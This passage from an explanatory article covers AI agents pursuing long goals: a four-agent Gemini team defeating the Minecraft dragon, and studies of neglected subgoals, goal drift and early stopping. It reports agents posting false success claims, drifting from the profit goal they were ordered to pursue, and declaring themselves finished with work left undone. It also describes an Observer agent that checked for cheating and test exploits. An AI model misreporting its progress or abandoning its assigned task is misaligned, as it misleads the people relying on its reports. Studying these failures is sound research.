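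The team spent about half the run on the dragon, which killed the players 69 times. Ten crystals on tall pillars kept restoring its health. The team had been in the End for almost eight hours when auratian pointed this out and found a way to reach the crystals by climbing on stacked dirt. Destroying them took another 4 hours and 40 minutes, and the dragon died 39 minutes later. The agents could already stack dirt and hit things, so they had lacked only the right subgoal for those eight hours.

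### Conditions, checks and cost

A fifth Gemini agent, the Observer, followed the run without playing. It checked the players' claims against the records and looked for cheating, such as exploiting a flaw in the test. It reported none, and the researchers, who read a sample of the logs, also reported none. The Observer ran on the same model as the players, so it might have missed the same things they did. However, the game server recorded the win, so that result does not depend on the Observer's judgement.

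The players also corrected false reports. One of auratian's programs posted a message claiming a success that had not happened, and auratian withdrew the claim two minutes later. One second after burning to death, janesick reported returning with twelve blaze powder, and gyldenia pointed out the contradiction. If a team plans from shared messages, an uncorrected false report could send everyone on to the next step too early.

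Several conditions made the task easier or limit what it shows:

- The difficulty was set to Easy, so monsters did less damage than on Normal or Hard.
- The agents received structured data instead of a picture. Mineflayer told them exactly which blocks were nearby, including blocks behind solid rock, and its pathfinding plugin planned their routes. They could even read the dragon's internal state.
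- Gemini 4 Argon already knew a great deal about *Minecraft* and Mineflayer from its training data.
- This was a single run, so it doesn't show how often such a team would succeed.

Faldor and colleagues estimate that the players' use of the model up to the win cost $520 at introductory prices, or $1,040 at standard prices. Engadget gives $810 and $1,620, but those figures also cover the Observer and a day of activity after the win.

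Before the dragon died, the players ran about 100 programs an hour. In the extra day afterwards, they ran only 56 in total. This suggests that the order had been driving their activity, although the drop may have had other causes.

### Earlier dragon kills

Two community projects had killed the dragon in September 2026. AI Bengineering used Claude Opus 5, and Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours* gives the details of its run. The engineer Ronak Malde used GPT-6 Astra as planner and the fast model Jev as executor, much like JEV-Star in *StarCraft II*. ASCII.jp's *AIがマイクラのラスボスを8分43秒で討伐 「考えるAstra」と「即断するJev」の分業が面白い* describes his run.

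| | AI Bengineering | Malde | Gemini team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | Normal | Peaceful | Easy |
| What people supplied | 37 ready-made tools | A chosen world and route, with known coordinates | The standard Mineflayer library |
| Time | 3 hours 56 minutes | 8 minutes 43 seconds | 27 hours 14 minutes |
| Model cost | About $93 | Under $1 | About $520 |

Malde's agent was about 190 times as fast as the Gemini team, but it was given a route and coordinates in advance, so it had little need to scout. The Claude agent faced stronger monsters and died only once, but its tools already handled many of the smaller problems that the Gemini agents wrote their own programs to solve. The times are therefore weak evidence of which model is better at choosing subgoals.

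### Where the scouting came from

The Gemini agents searched for food, a fortress and a stronghold because they needed them to reach the dragon. Huang and colleagues rewarded ROA-Star for scouting, but the Gemini agents needed no such reward. They also chose their own subgoals, some of which were surprising. At one point, all four players jumped to their deaths within six minutes so that the game would reset a dragon that had got stuck. Human players use the same shortcut, and the order allowed it because it didn't say that the characters had to stay alive.

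The agents may have worked out these subgoals from the order, or they may have remembered the usual way to beat the game. They were slow to attack the crystals, which suggests they were not simply following a remembered guide, since guides commonly explain what the crystals do.

Faldor and colleagues gave only one instruction, so their run has no comparison from which to measure the instruction's effect. Killing the dragon is also the best-known ending of *Minecraft*, and a model that has read about the game might attempt it without being asked. Trying a different instruction would be a better test. A team told to build a village should have no reason to look for a stronghold, and a team given the stronghold's coordinates should go straight there.

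### Subgoals that agents neglect

In *Minecraft*, an agent cannot reach the End until it has found the stronghold. Other information is easier to ignore because the agent can carry on for a long time without it.

*CivBench* (Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) tested this in *Civilization VI*, a strategy game in which empires compete to win in one of six ways. Language models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 played 23 full games. Each agent saw only the information it requested. Its written guidance advised it to check every 20 turns how close its rivals were to winning, but the agents checked only every 30 to 75 turns. They lost 20 games, and in 8 of these they did not check in the last 20 turns, when a check would have revealed the threat.

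The agents also failed to carry out many of their own plans. Andrews and colleagues took 142 specific commitments from the agents' diaries, such as founding a second city, and looked at what happened in the next ten turns. They scored each agent as

(number carried out + ½ × number partly carried out) / total number.

An agent that fully carried out five of ten commitments and partly carried out two would score 60 per cent. Actual scores ranged from 48 to 66 per cent, depending on the model. Allowing 20 turns instead of 10 raised the overall score only from 58 to 63 per cent, so most of the missing actions did not happen in the extra ten turns either. Agents may have dropped some of them after sensibly changing their plans, which the measure counts as failure.

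Andrews and colleagues interpret both results as failures to follow guidance, not as a lack of capability. This is convincing for a single check, which takes one command, but remembering to check throughout a 300-turn game is arguably itself a skill. The researchers also did not show that more checks would have prevented any of the defeats.

In *AgentOdyssey*, Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in text adventures with newly invented items and rules. They excluded any game whose world a language model could already answer questions about, so the agents could not rely on remembered guides as they could in *Minecraft*. The agents often refused to pick up objects unrelated to their current quest, even ones they would later need to make something important. They were good at immediate subgoals but often failed to return to the main goal afterwards. The best of the four agents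 compared across six games completed an average of 48 per cent of the main quest.

In Everitt and colleagues' study, language models also took too few measurements before building their towers. These studies suggest that agents set themselves a subgoal more reliably when they cannot continue without it than when it only improves their chances later. Scouting in a strategy game usually only improves later chances. All three studies used models older than Gemini 4 Argon, so newer models may do better.

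### Drifting from the order and stopping early

*Technical Report* (2025), a study of language-model agents, uses the term *goal drift* for an agent's tendency to move away from its original instruction over time. This can happen when the agent starts to treat a subgoal as its permanent goal.

The clearest recent experiments use simulated share trading instead of games. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ordered agents to maximise profit while messages urged them to invest in companies with low emissions. They measured drift as

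½ − ½ × (money in line with the order − money against it) / total budget.

An agent that invested $70 of every $100 as ordered and $30 against the order would score 0.3 for drift. GPT-4o-mini drifted, but the newer models tested, all from 2025, scored almost zero over 30 steps.

In another version, the agents had to minimise emissions until they reached a threshold and then switch to maximising profit. Most of the newer models noticed when to switch, but some did not follow the new goal fully. When several of these models took over from GPT-4o-mini partway through a long run, they correctly identified the new goal and put new money into profitable companies, but they kept the low-emission shares that GPT-4o-mini had bought under the old one.

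Taking over from an agent that had drifted made many of the newer models drift as well. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. The effect could matter for game agents that share notes or continue from a record of earlier play, although nobody has shown it in a long game.

Agents can also stop before they have finished. *WeaveBench* (2026) describes a run in which GPT-5.5 had to play five rounds of a word game and produce six files. It stopped with four files missing and about 160 steps still available. The paper attributes this to the full list of files dropping out of the model's attention. But the model wrote in its own report that files were missing, so it had not forgotten them entirely.

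*BABA-Bench* (2026) measured early stopping in simulated cases where an agent acts on behalf of a patient. Of 1,053 incomplete runs, 71 per cent ended because the agent declared itself finished while required work remained, and 219 ended because it ran out of actions. In a follow-up experiment, two of the models mainly had difficulty finding a route to the goal. When the researchers gave them a safe plan, both could usually carry it out.
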